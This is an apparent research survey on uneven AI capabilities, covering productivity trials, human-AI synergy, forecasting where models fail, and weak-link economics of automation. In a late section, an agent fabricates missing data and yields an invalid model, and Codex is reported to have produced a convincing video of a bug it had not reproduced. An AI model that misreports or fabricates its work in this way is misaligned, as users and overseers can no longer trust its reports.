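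Even when the coin toss allowed AI, the developers were free to work without it. If they had known where it would help, they could have used it only there and lost no time. The slowdown is therefore good evidence for Gans's view that the trouble comes from not knowing where the gaps are. Poor estimating in general doesn't explain it, because their forecasts of how long each job would take were fairly good, with correlations of about 0.6 between forecast and actual times. Some may have accepted slower work because using AI was less tiring, as a few reported. That could explain why they kept using AI, but not why they thought it had made them faster.

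The consultants on the brand case finished early and more of them were wrong, while the developers finished late with code of about the same quality. One likely reason is that the developers checked what the AI gave them, and their projects would have rejected bad code anyway. An AI that often fails slows down workers who check its output carefully and leads the others to make more mistakes, so a trial that measures only speed or only quality can miss the loss.

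Becker and colleagues warn against applying the result to other settings. People starting a small project, or working on code they don't know, might gain a lot from the same tools.

### What happened with newer tools

METR began a second trial in August 2025, when developers were adopting agents such as Claude Code and Codex. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports results from more than 800 tasks and 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first trial.

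| | Change in time per task with AI | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025, original 16 developers | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Late 2025, 10 of the same developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Late 2025, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

The returning developers seem to have gone from losing time to saving it within a year. But both later intervals include zero, and METR (2026) calls the new data unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% of those who took part said they held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One said he avoided tasks that would take him 20 hours but that AI could finish in two. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably made recruitment harder.

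Holding back tasks from a trial can hide most of the gain from AI. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take ten hours by hand. AI cuts seven of them to nine hours each and the other three to two hours each, so all ten take 69 hours instead of 100. If the developer holds back those three, the trial will measure a saving of 10%, although the saving across all ten is 31%.

For this reason, METR thinks that the true speedup was probably larger than the measured one, and that developers were faster with AI by early 2026 than a year before. Both seem likely, but the data can't show how large either difference was. Some developers worked on something else while an agent ran, so the time spent on a task was hard to define. Some also produced work of a different quality when they used AI, or wrote more tests and documentation.

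A researcher at METR (2026) tried another method, using 5,305 records of work that seven METR technical staff did with Claude Code in January 2026. A language model estimated how long each task would have taken an experienced engineer without AI, and the researcher compared these estimates with the time people actually spent. The estimated time savings ranged from about 1.5 to 13 times. The researcher treats these figures as a soft upper limit and believes the true effect on productivity is much smaller. One likely reason is that people ask an agent for things they would never have spent a day on themselves.

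### Whether weaker or stronger workers gain more

The evidence conflicts on how workers' skill affects what they gain from AI. In customer support, beginners gained the most. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied more than 5,000 support agents at a company that sells business software. In 2020 and 2021 the company gradually introduced a tool built on GPT-3 that suggested replies during customer chats. The researchers compared agents who had the tool with those who didn't have it yet, mostly without random assignment. Agents with the tool resolved about 14% to 15% more problems per hour, and the gain for novices was 34%, according to *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026). The most experienced agents gained very little. The tool had learned from past chats which replies worked well, so it may have passed the best agents' habits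 on to new ones.

Early coding assistants had a similar effect. In three field experiments at large firms, developers with an assistant completed 26% more tasks on average, and *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) reports that the less experienced developers gained the most. The slowdown METR measured fits this pattern, since the developers in its study were highly experienced and lost the most time on the work they knew best.

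The opposite happened among small firms in Kenya. *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis, Clarke and colleagues, 2023) studied 640 business owners and gave a random group a GPT-4 assistant that answered business questions over WhatsApp. On average, the assistant made no difference to how the businesses did. But businesses that had been doing well did about 15% better with it, and those that had been struggling did about 8% worse. The struggling owners tended to ask for help with harder problems.

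How much the worker has to decide may explain part of this conflict. A support agent receives a reply that fits the customer's question and can send it with little change, so the AI makes up for a lack of skill. A shop owner receives several pieces of general advice and has to choose one that suits the shop and carry it out, so the result depends on the owner's judgment. This is a guess from comparing very different studies, though *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (2026) also concludes that who gains most depends on the tool.

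Skill at using AI may also matter more than skill at the work. Anand and Idan (2026), in *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*, randomly assigned people to teach themselves a technical subject with a language model or with traditional materials. AI improved performance on average. Grades and prior knowledge did not predict who gained, but the ability to get useful answers out of the model, filter them and check them did. Participants who were bad at this gained little and sometimes did worse than they would have without AI. Giving people a map of the subject's main concepts made the results less unequal, so a firm may be able to help its weaker users by telling them what a complete answer should contain.

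AI can also stand in for a colleague with different expertise. *The Cybernetic Teammate* (2025), by several of the researchers behind the consultants' experiment, reports a trial with 776 professionals at Procter & Gamble. They developed ideas for real products, alone or in pairs that combined a technical and a commercial specialist, with or without a tool based on GPT-4. Compared with people working alone without AI, pairs without AI scored 0.24 standard deviations higher, individuals with AI 0.37, and pairs with AI 0.39. With AI, a second person barely raised the average score, though pairs produced more of the very best ideas. Without AI, technical staff mostly proposed technical ideas and commercial staff commercial ones, but with AI this difference largely disappeared. The trial tested creative work much like the shoe launch and included no task like the brand case.

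It is also unclear what happens to people's skills when the AI is taken away. During outages of the customer-support tool, agents who had used it still handled chats faster than before they got it, which suggests that they had learned from it. Doctors who look for growths in the bowel may have lost skill instead. Margondai and colleagues cite a study in which, after hospitals introduced AI assistance, experienced doctors' detection rate in examinations without AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The study covered only 19 doctors, and the patients before and after differed in ways that affect detection, so the result is little more than a reason to look for lost skills elsewhere.

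### People with AI compared with AI alone

Most of these trials compare people who have AI with people who don't. For decisions such as a diagnosis, it also matters how well the AI would do by itself. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*, combined the results of 106 experiments that measured all three. They define synergy as

synergy = result of people with AI − result of people alone or AI alone, whichever is better

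On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better.

How well people and AI did together depended a lot on which was better alone. In one experiment on identifying birds in photographs, people were right 81% of the time, AI 73%, and people with AI 90%. In another on spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, AI 73%, and people with AI 69%. The people who were good at identifying birds could probably tell when to overrule the AI. The people who could barely tell fake reviews from real ones had little basis for overruling it, and made the results worse when they did. Across all the experiments, synergy averaged +0.46 where people were better alone and −0.54 where AI was.

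Synergy also varied with the type of task, averaging −0.27 when people made a decision and +0.19 when they created something, such as a text or an image. The difference was statistically significant, but the gain on creative tasks, which made up only about a tenth of the comparisons, was not clearly different from zero. A person writing with AI can keep its good sentences and replace the bad ones, whereas someone choosing between two diagnoses has to accept or reject the whole answer. The consultants' results fit this pattern, but they also fit the simpler explanation that GPT-4 was good at one task and wrong about the other.

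The averages may not apply to current AI. Margondai and colleagues point out that most of the experiments came before the leading language models, and that many used simple systems that sort things into categories. The experiments' results also varied greatly, and statisticians estimate that almost 98% of that variation reflects real differences rather than chance, so the average is a poor guide to any single use.

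But a trial with doctors found the same problem with a language model. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), Goh, Gallo and colleagues gave 50 doctors written cases to diagnose and randomly assigned half of them to use GPT-4 as well as their usual reference sources. The doctors with GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, against 74% for the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored about 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it.

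The doctors seem to have made too little use of GPT-4 when it was right, whereas people working on the brand case trusted it when it was wrong. This may be partly because the doctors had no training in prompting it, while the researchers wrote a careful prompt for GPT-4 when it worked alone. Written cases also leave out the work of talking to patients to find out what is wrong.

Some of the same researchers then tested decisions about treatment and care, with 92 doctors. This time, doctors with GPT-4 scored 6.5 percentage points higher than those without it, and about the same as GPT-4 alone. The benefit of the same model can therefore vary between two parts of one profession. In both trials, doctors with GPT-4 did no better on written cases than GPT-4 alone.

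### Agents and the models of 2026

Nearly all of these trials used models that developers have since replaced. Midwest Frontier AI points out that even the Minnesota trial, published in April 2026, used a model to which Google had released a successor the previous autumn. Older trials can still show how people behave when an AI gives them good or bad advice, but not which tasks current models do well or badly.

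No randomised trial seems to have compared professionals using the best models of late 2026 with professionals using no AI. METR's recruitment problems suggest that such a trial would be hard to run, at least with software developers. The newest evidence therefore comes from data on ordinary work, a comparison of two models, and a small study of people using an agent.

*Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026) studied tens of thousands of Microsoft engineers between January and April 2026. The company had made two coding agents available, Claude Code and GitHub's Copilot CLI. Engineers who took them up merged about 24% more pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project's code, than the researchers estimate they would have otherwise. The increase lasted all four months. Microsoft's engineers already had older AI tools, so the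 estimate measures what the agents added to those tools.

The engineers chose whether to use the agents, and those who had been producing more code were more likely to try them. Murphy-Hill and colleagues had to separate the effect of the agents from this difference statistically, which is less reliable than assigning the agents at random. They also acknowledge that counting merged pull requests doesn't measure the value those requests deliver. Among earlier field experiments that did assign AI at random, some found no significant change in merged pull requests and another found a significant rise.

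Agents may speed up writing code while making it harder to review. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) used records from 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. Coding became more productive, but after firms adopted agents, reviews took longer and involved more comments, and reviewers sent back a larger share of changes for revision. Measuring only the person using the agent would miss this extra work for colleagues.

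Of the randomised comparisons here, only a pilot in METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) tests a model about as capable as those of the second half of 2026. It randomly gave participants either Claude Fable 5, released in June, or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Each participant had eight hours of active work to make a model-training program run faster. The Fable 5 group matched the Opus 4.6 group's eight-hour result after about 4.4 hours, which makes them 1.8 times as fast.

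This is a large difference between two models released only months apart. The comparison also avoids the problem of developers holding back tasks, because everyone does the same one. But a computer can time a program automatically, so both the model and its user get immediate feedback on whether a change helped. The 1.8 may be much too high for work without an automatic score.

Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, chose a task with no such score. They asked 20 designers, product managers, software engineers and data scientists to do an exercise that a large software company had used to assess job applicants. Participants had 30 minutes to work with a GitHub Copilot agent, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, to build a model that predicts which employees will leave a company. The data did not record who had left, and the researchers pointed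 this out in the instructions.

Without human guidance, the agent makes up the missing information, which makes the result meaningless. For example, it might label everyone who works long hours and has few meetings as a leaver, then train a model to predict leavers from their hours and meetings. The model appears to be more than 90% accurate, but it has only learned the rule the agent used to create the labels. Eleven of the 15 participants who handed in a trained model had made this mistake.

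Participants who delegated more to the agent finished more of the exercise, but their work was more likely to be invalid. Those with more expertise in data science more often broke the problem into parts and checked the agent's work, and they finished less. The same tradeoff separates METR's developers, who lost time, from the BCG consultants, who lost accuracy. Participants who trusted the agent more felt more confident and satisfied, but their work was no better.

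Ma and colleagues present these findings as hypotheses because they studied only 20 people and did not assign how much each person delegated. They also picked a task that the agent fails, so, as with the brand case, the result can't show how common such failures are. No one did the exercise without AI. Applicants for the job had several days to do it, and most people working alone for 30 minutes might have produced no model.

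The study shows that a 2026 agent can still produce a convincing wrong answer to a realistic professional task, and that many professionals will hand it in. The danger is probably greatest when people use AI for work they weren't trained to do. Ma and colleagues cite an analysis that found 16.8% of ChatGPT use at work involves tasks outside the user's occupation.

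## Whether people and models can tell in advance where AI will fail

The people who handed in a meaningless model of which employees would leave might have checked it if they had expected the agent to make up missing data. People's expectations about what other people can do are usually right, since someone who can do calculus can nearly always add. People reason about AI in the same way, but their expectations are much less reliable.

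### What people conclude from one answer

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan collected 18,972 examples of this reasoning in an online survey for *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (2024). Respondents estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, then saw how it had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The questions came from 79 benchmark tasks, including law, literature and keeping track of who plays where on a soccer team. The survey didn't name the model, so respondents couldn't use what they knew about a particular one.

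With most random pairs of questions, people didn't change their estimate, so Vafa and colleagues trained language models to predict which pairs would change people's minds and steered the survey towards those. The best predictor was BERT, a small model from 2018, with an AUC of 0.81. Given one pair that changed people's minds and one that didn't, it would pick out the first about 81% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. GPT-4, given ten examples, had an AUC of 0.64. People's conclusions about AI therefore follow a pattern, part of which is that a wrong answer changes their minds more often than a right one.

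Seeing a model succeed at one task often misleads people about whether it will succeed at another. People who saw Llama-2 70B work out an economic quantity became more confident that it could solve a basic arithmetic problem, which it got wrong. The model also tracked the players' positions correctly in one soccer question but failed on another with almost the same wording.

When people misjudge what a model can do, a more capable model can be worse in use. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can do only arithmetic, and another that can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. Users soon learn to give the first model only arithmetic, and it is always right. They assume the second can do all maths, and if they give it equal amounts of all three kinds, it is wrong a third of the time.

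To look for this effect in real models, Vafa and colleagues scored people's beliefs about eight of them, using BERT to stand in for the people. For each question the score is

score = y × b + α × (1 − y) × (1 − b)

where y is 1 if the model answers correctly and 0 if it doesn't, b is the person's belief that it will, and α is how much more a wrong answer matters than a right one. They then rescaled the average to run from 0 to 1. When α is 1, which suits someone who would use a model whenever it is more likely right than wrong, GPT-4 had the best score, at 0.569. When α is 99, which suits someone who wants to be 99% sure, GPT-4 had the worst score, at 0.379, and the much weaker Alpaca 7B had the best, at 0.392.

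That reversal is the paper's best-known result, but the difference is tiny. With α at 99, the score depends almost entirely on how much people doubted the model, on average, on questions it got wrong. People would have given GPT-4 roughly a 62% chance of correctly answering the questions it failed, and Alpaca 61%. The scores come from 500 sampled pairs, so a one-point difference could easily be chance. The more convincing finding is that people were no better at predicting GPT-4's failures than Alpaca's, even though GPT-4 was far more capable. They also had little information to use, since the questions in most of the sampled pairs were unrelated.

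### Treating AI as if it found the same things hard

There doesn't seem to be a direct replication with newer models, but other experiments have had similar results. *Human Learning about AI* (Dreyfuss and Raux, 2024) used 414 school maths problems. ChatGPT 3.5 got 82% of them right and the average person 67%, but ChatGPT did no better on the problems people found easy than on those they found hard. Even so, participants' predictions for ChatGPT fell as problems got harder for people, about half as steeply as their predictions for another person.

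In a second experiment, participants assigned each of 60 problems to a person or the AI, then saw whether their choice had succeeded. People were right on 78% of the easy problems and 23% of the hard ones, while the AI was right on 66% of both, so the best policy was to give people the easy problems and the AI the hard ones. Even after this feedback, 34% of participants chose the AI for everything when it had a name and typed out its answers like a chatbot. When the researchers presented it as a "black box", only 15% did, and 73% chose the best policy, compared with 55% for the chatbot version.

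That is a large effect for a change of presentation, though it comes from only 117 people and is barely statistically significant. The mistake also did fairly little harm. Over ten problems of each kind, the best policy would get about 14.4 right, and using the AI for everything would get 13.2. The harm would be greater in work where the AI does worse on its weak tasks or where those tasks matter more.

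People can also trust AI too little for the same reason. Dreyfuss and Raux showed parents useless answers from a chatbot that gives parenting advice. Some were misunderstandings a person might make, such as explaining where to install a car seat when the parent had asked which brand to buy. Others were stranger, such as recommending a brand of baby food instead. Parents rated both kinds equally useless, but 39% of those who saw the stranger answers wanted a link to the chatbot, compared with 49% of those who saw the more human mistakes. Most of the chatbot's answers were very useful.

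Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, followed 240 people as they moved between checking grammar, planning trips and answering questions about pictures with one simulated AI, whose accuracy differed by task. For every 10 points higher that people rated the AI at the end of one task, their starting estimate for the next was 3 to 4 points higher. Within each task, they changed their estimates about half as much as the evidence justified.

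Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others, so success at grammar is some evidence of general ability. Biswas and colleagues are therefore too strict when they argue that a rational user would start afresh with each task. The slow learning is more worrying, since a user who begins with the wrong estimate needs about twice as much experience to correct it. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) similarly found that people expected the abilities of earlier AI systems to be correlated, and kept expecting this after seeing evidence against it.

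### Recruiters who paid less attention to better AI

If people judge an AI by its average performance, a better average could make them stop looking for its mistakes. Dell'Acqua, who later led the consultants' experiment, tested this in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*. He hired 181 professional recruiters to decide which of 44 job applicants were good enough at maths to interview. He randomly assigned each recruiter either no AI or one that was right about 75%, 85% or nearly 100% of the time, and told them which they had. The applications used data from an international skills survey, so he knew how good at maths each applicant was.

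| | No AI | 75% AI | 85% AI | Near-perfect AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI's advice | – | 53% | 74% | 85% |
| Seconds per application | 20 | 30 | 19 | 19 |
| Correct decisions | 72.3% | 75.4% | 74.4% | 84.8% |

Recruiters with the 75% AI spent about 11 seconds longer on each application than those with the 85% AI, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. The study is weak evidence that better AI leads to worse decisions, though people often cite it as proof. The gap in correct decisions is one percentage point and far from statistically significant. On a ten-point scale that also counted the recruiters' confidence, those with the worse AI scored 0.2 points higher, a difference of borderline significance. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, doubts that the difference in accuracy would replicate. He also notes that the instructions contained warmer praise for the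 better AI, which could have caused part of the effect.

Collins's more damaging point is that recruiters with the 85% AI would have been right 85% of the time if they had always followed it, but they were right only 74% of the time. They were paying less attention, yet they still overruled the AI too often. Even the recruiters who knew that their AI was almost never wrong rejected about 15% of its recommendations.

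Dell'Acqua's model helps explain when attention matters. In it, a recruiter can spend effort C to find out for certain whether an applicant is good. This is worthwhile only if the AI's advice leaves the chance that the applicant is good between C and 1 − C. If C is 0.1, a recruiter who is 92% sure won't check, and will be wrong 8% of the time. A better AI leaves more applicants outside that range, so the recruiter checks fewer of them and more of the AI's mistakes get through. The danger comes from AI that is neither useless nor perfect, because the recruiter checks everyone when the AI is useless, and a perfect AI makes no mistakes.

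In the model, checking always gives the right answer, but the recruiters were right only 72% of the time without AI. Paying attention is worth much more when the person knows more than the AI, as the consultants did on the brand case. The loss from relying on AI there was large and clear.

### Attempts to make people rely on AI less blindly

A general warning doesn't seem to be enough, since the consultants who had half an hour of training and an explicit caution still did badly on the brand case. Teaching people about specific weaknesses is more promising, but when an earlier team tried this with GPT-3.5, people who used the model got no more answers right afterwards. Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues investigated why in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (2025).

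They first checked whether the models had weak skills that people could be taught to recognise. They sorted 4,900 school maths problems by the skill each one required, and looked for skills on which a model got at least a third of its answers wrong. GPT-3.5 had five such skills, which accounted for 37.6% of all its errors. GPT-4o had one, which accounted for 11.2%, so someone who learned to recognise it would still be unprepared for almost nine in ten of the model's mistakes. Part of this drop is because a better model will have fewer skills below any fixed standard, but it also means that simple rules about what to avoid become less useful as models improve.

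Stringham and colleagues then measured whether people could predict when a model would fail. In their user study, teaching people the model's weak spots made them better at this. The earlier study had measured whether people got the right answer in the end, and a person who correctly distrusts the AI on a problem may not be able to solve it either. Knowing that the AI's answer is doubtful is enough for a manager who can pass the problem to an expert, but someone working alone also needs another way to get the answer.

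Another remedy is to make people think before they accept the AI's recommendation, for example by having them decide before they see it. Vafa and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, *To Trust or to Think*, which found that such measures can reduce overreliance. But these measures also take up some of the time the AI was supposed to save, and they can help only if the person's first thought has a reasonable chance of being right. For the recruiters using the 85% AI, more independent thinking might have made the results worse.

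### Forecasting from the demands of a task

People can compare what a task requires with what the model can do, instead of relying on intuition. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues developed 18 scales for this in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025). Eleven cover mental abilities, such as logical reasoning and understanding what other people think, and five cover kinds of knowledge. The last two cover how unusual the task is and how much of it there is. The amount matters because getting ten easy sums all right is harder than getting one right.

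A language model follows written instructions to rate each question from 0 to 5 or more on every scale. For example, a question might describe a girl who leaves her marble in a basket and ask where she will look for it after someone has moved it. That question could get a 4 for understanding other people and a 0 for quantitative reasoning.

The researchers then gave 15 models the same 16,108 rated questions. A model's ability on each scale is the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time. Suppose a model has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales, and a question demands 0, 4, 1 and 0. The model will probably fail, because its ability on the second scale is only 2 and the question demands 4. For more precise forecasts, Zhou and colleagues trained a simple program on each model's results. The program takes the question's 18 ratings, plus one for how hard the answer is to guess,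 and estimates the probability that the model will answer correctly.

| Questions the program had to forecast | AUC | Average error in the stated probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| From tasks it had seen | 0.84 | 1 point |
| From new tasks | 0.81 | 2 points |
| From new benchmarks | 0.75 | 4 points |

A benchmark average would have an AUC of 0.5, because it gives every question the same chance of being answered correctly. The forecasts do much better, though they are far from certain. If a model is right 84% of the time, as OpenAI's o1 was on these questions, checking the fifth of its answers with the lowest forecasts would catch about 60% of its mistakes at an AUC of 0.84 and slightly under half at 0.75. This assumes that the forecasts for right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width. Checking a random fifth would catch 20%. On new benchmarks, about one in ten of the unchecked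 answers would still be wrong.

This work is the best evidence so far that people could predict much of the unevenness. The program learns from the model's own results, so it doesn't rely on AI and people finding the same things hard. *Nature* published the work in April 2026, according to Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks* (2026).

The figures may be lower for current models and ordinary work. The most capable model in the study was o1, from 2024, and Zhou and colleagues had too few very hard questions to find the limits of the best models. On new benchmarks, AUC fell by 0.05 to 0.11 for models that reason at length, as the leading ones now do, but by at most 0.06 for the others. All the questions had answers that a computer could grade, and few resembled the work of an agent.

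Forecasts for whole subjects may be too broad, though they would be easier to use. *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025) found that a model's accuracy varied greatly between prediction tasks that used the same dataset, and that expertise in the subject didn't explain the variation. So if a model does well at one kind of prediction from a hospital's records, the hospital can't assume it will do well at another.

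People who know a subject well can sometimes predict where models will fail without using scales. In *SciPredict* (2026), models tried to predict the results of scientific experiments, and they were more accurate on the predictions that human experts rated as easier and more feasible. This seems to conflict with the findings on school maths problems, where difficulty for humans did not predict how well models did. One possible reason is that experts can see when a description leaves out something the result depends on, which would make the result harder for any person or model to predict.

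### Whether models know when they will be wrong

The models' own ratings in *SciPredict* were a worse guide to their accuracy than the experts' ratings. This matters because the easiest remedy for users would be a chatbot that shows a reliable probability next to each answer, so that they would not have to learn its weak spots.

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) tested whether models could predict their own success on 1,140 programming tasks. Each model estimated its chance of solving a task before attempting it. Every model was overconfident, but most were somewhat better than chance at distinguishing the tasks they would solve from those they wouldn't. Only the Claude models got better at distinguishing them as they became more capable, and most Claude models were still worse at it than several Llama and GPT models.

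Overconfidence is the easier fault to correct. If a model is right on 70% of the tasks where it gives itself a 90% chance of being right, the developer can display 70% instead. Predicting which tasks it will solve takes a better signal, and the answers themselves may contain one. *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* found that models' ratings of their own ability at a kind of task were fairly unreliable. But when the same models estimated the probability of an event, they were more accurate when their estimate was close to 0 or 1. A user could accept those estimates and send the other cases to a person.

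Long agent tasks are harder to forecast because small errors in estimating the chance of success at each step compound. Suppose a task has 50 steps that must all go right, and the agent predicts a 99% chance of success at each one when the true chance is 97%. It will predict a 61% chance of finishing the task, when the true chance is 22%. Agents can detect and fix some mistakes, so the real gap may be smaller. Users also can't rely on the agent's own account afterwards, as the programmer found when Codex made a convincing video of a bug it hadn't reproduced.

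Trying the task may be a better guide than asking the agent. On most software tasks of about two hours, GPT-5 either succeeded in all of METR's repeated runs or failed in all of them, so carefully checking one result would usually show whether later attempts would succeed. This works for a firm's weekly report, but not for a job it does only once.

### How long the knowledge lasts

Even for routine work, it takes many checks to show that an AI is reliable. If someone checks 10 answers of one kind and finds no mistakes, the true error rate could still be as high as 26%. After 30 answers without a mistake, the rate is probably below 10%, and it takes about 300 to show that it is probably below 1%. Someone who checks one answer to a single kind of task each working day would need six weeks to reach 30. Developers now release new models every few months, so a careful user may have only a few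 months to benefit before having to start again. People who learn half as fast as they should, as those in Biswas and colleagues' experiment did, would have even less time.

Users wouldn't have to start from nothing with each new version, since it usually shares many of the old one's strengths. A user who keeps the 30 tasks and their correct answers can run them again in an afternoon. Researchers can do the same on a larger scale. Once a new model has answered Zhou and colleagues' questions, their program takes four seconds to train, and a much smaller set of questions gives nearly the same profile. It takes longer to keep the questions hard enough and to get the results to users before they form their own impressions. Morris and colleagues suggest comparing a model's measured profile with the one its users perceive, which would show where those impressions are wrong.

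Knowledge of the work stays useful for predicting failures longer than knowledge of any AI model does. In the exercise with the missing data on who had left the company, anyone who knew that nobody can train such a model without those records could have predicted trouble with any agent, including ones that don't exist yet. People who use AI for work outside their own field are the least able to make predictions like this.

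## Whether one weak task keeps a person in the job

AI can take over most of the tasks in a job and still be unable to do the job. If the other tasks depend on one it can't do, the employer still needs a person. This is the main reason to expect uneven AI to leave people in work, and it is a good one, but it doesn't show how many people will stay or for how long.

### The arithmetic of a weak step

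Suppose an agent has to get 20 steps right to finish a piece of work. It gets each of the first 19 right 99.9% of the time, but the last one only 50% of the time. If success on one step doesn't affect the others, its chance of finishing is

0.999¹⁹ × 0.5 ≈ 0.49

Making the 19 good steps perfect would raise the overall success rate from 49% to 50%, while improving the weak step to 90% would raise it to 88%. Almost all the possible improvement is therefore in the weak step.

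If a person does the weak step, getting it right 99% of the time, and the agent does the rest, the total would rise to 97%. That person does only one step in 20 but nearly doubles the amount of finished work, so an employer has good reason to pay them well. The employer loses that reason once the agent also gets the step right 99% of the time.

The calculation assumes that every step is essential and that nobody repairs a mistake later. Much real work tolerates some mistakes or allows them to be fixed. A report with one clumsy paragraph is still useful, and an agent that can tell when its code has failed can try again. If the agent could recognise its failures on the weak step, one more independent attempt would raise its success rate on that step from 50% to 75%. The argument therefore applies best to work in which a single error spoils the result and nobody notices in time.

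### Weak links across the economy

Economists make the same argument about whole economies, and call the limiting tasks weak links. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, points out that a desktop computer has 100 million times as many transistors as people could use in the 1970s, yet nobody is 100 million times as productive. A computer inverts a matrix almost instantly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert. Jones thinks AI may well speed up economic growth, but that the large gains won't come until it has taken over the vast majority of weak links.

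Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, put this into an equation. If Y₁, Y₂ and so on are the amounts of each task that an economy gets done, total output is

Y = (Y₁^((σ−1)/σ) + Y₂^((σ−1)/σ) + …)^(σ/(σ−1))

where σ (sigma) measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. They set σ below 1, which makes every task essential. With two tasks and σ = 0.5, the equation becomes Y = 1 ÷ (1/Y₁ + 1/Y₂). If the economy does 2 units of each task, output is 1. If machines then do ten times as much of the first task, output rises to 1.8, and if they do an infinite amount of it, output rises to 2. After that, only the second task matters.

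Jones and Tonetti fitted a model of this kind to American data since 1950 and used it to project future growth. If AI continues the historical pattern, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If AI makes the whole economy automate as fast as the computer industry has, growth explodes, but not until around 2060, when machines take over the last weak links.

These dates are uncertain. Jones and Tonetti call the numbers preliminary, and they used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to find out which tasks machines had taken over in each year, a step they describe as "heroic". Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) argues, more fundamentally, that Jones's slow growth comes almost entirely from assuming that unautomated tasks hold back everything else. His long tail of such tasks comes from a century of machines that each did one kind of thing, but a general-purpose AI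 might take over much of the tail at about the same time. The first two views of jaggedness disagree on the same point. The model can't settle it, because how fast machines reach the last tasks depends on what the modeller takes from history.

### Why the last human task can gain value

Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, apply the idea to a single job. The name refers to the space shuttle Challenger, which was lost because one rubber seal, an O-ring, failed. Imas, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, goes through the model step by step. A worker has h hours for n tasks, and the quality of each task is the time spent on it multiplied by the worker's productivity, a. The value of the whole job is the qualities of all the tasks multiplied together, so before automation it is

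(a × h ÷ n)ⁿ

If AI takes over k of the tasks and does each at quality θ (theta), the worker spreads the same hours over the tasks that are left, and the value becomes

θᵏ × (a × h ÷ (n − k))ⁿ⁻ᵏ

Suppose a worker has two hours for a job with two tasks, and each hour spent on a task adds 1 to its quality. The job's value is the two qualities multiplied together. If the worker spends an hour on each task, both reach quality 1 and the job is worth 1. If AI takes over one task at quality 0.8, the worker can spend both hours on the other and reach quality 2. The job is then worth 1.6, even though the AI does its task worse than the worker did. Gans and Goldfarb call this the focus mechanism. It can raise the worker's pay, because the quality of the remaining task multiplies the quality of the AI's work.

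The model's assumption that twice the time gives twice the quality is optimistic. If the extra hour improved the second task by only 20%, the job would be worth 0.96, slightly less than before. Extra time probably helps with a difficult negotiation or an unusual diagnosis, but it does nothing for a form that only needs a signature. To find out whether the focus effect is real in a given job, an employer could start by asking what people in that job would do with a free afternoon at work.

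Higher pay for each worker doesn't mean more workers. In Imas's example, ten workers each make one calculator a day until each becomes able to make ten. If customers still want ten calculators a day, the firm keeps one worker. If a lower price brings in enough new customers, the firm hires more workers.

In May 2026 Amodei, who had warned in January about the loss of entry-level jobs, said that if AI automates 90% of a job, "everyone does the 10 percent of the job". Gans, in *The Last Ten Per Cent*, asks when that would be true. Suppose 20 people each spend a tenth of their time on a task that AI can't do, and AI takes over the rest of their work. If giving the task more attention improves the result, or customers want more of it, all 20 may stay. If not, the firm can give the task to two people full time and cut the other 18 jobs.

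Whether a firm can redraw a job this way depends on how easily it can separate the task from the others. In Silicon Continent's *The task is not the job*, the economist Luis Garicano calls a job a strong bundle when separation is expensive, and gives three reasons why it might be:

- Nobody can tell in advance which tasks will come up. A customer service firm in Hangzhou has used its own specialised model for two years but still needs people, because routine calls turn delicate without warning and constant handovers would cost too much.
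- Doing one task makes a person better at another. A radiologist who has talked to the patient reads the scan better.
- Somebody has to answer for the result. If AI drafts and a person signs, clients and regulators know whom to blame.

The first reason could weaken as AI gets better at delicate calls. The third doesn't depend on AI's abilities, though it may justify keeping only one person to sign off where there used to be a whole department.

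### Why the end can be sudden

In the same model that makes the last human task valuable, the firm also has a lot to gain from automating it. Suppose a firm pays $8 million a year to staff who do 20 tasks, and automating any one task costs $10 million, the figure Imas uses. If automating the first task saves 5% of the staff's time, it takes 25 years to pay for itself. Now suppose AI already does 19 of the tasks, and the staff have stayed on to do the last one well. Automating that task saves the whole $8 million a year and pays for itself in 15 months.

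One reader of Imas's post concluded that white-collar workers will become "more and more valuable - until suddenly, you're not". Gans and Goldfarb's results also suggest that automation happens in jumps. Automating one task changes the return on automating the others, so firms may adopt several tools together even when the AI has been improving smoothly.

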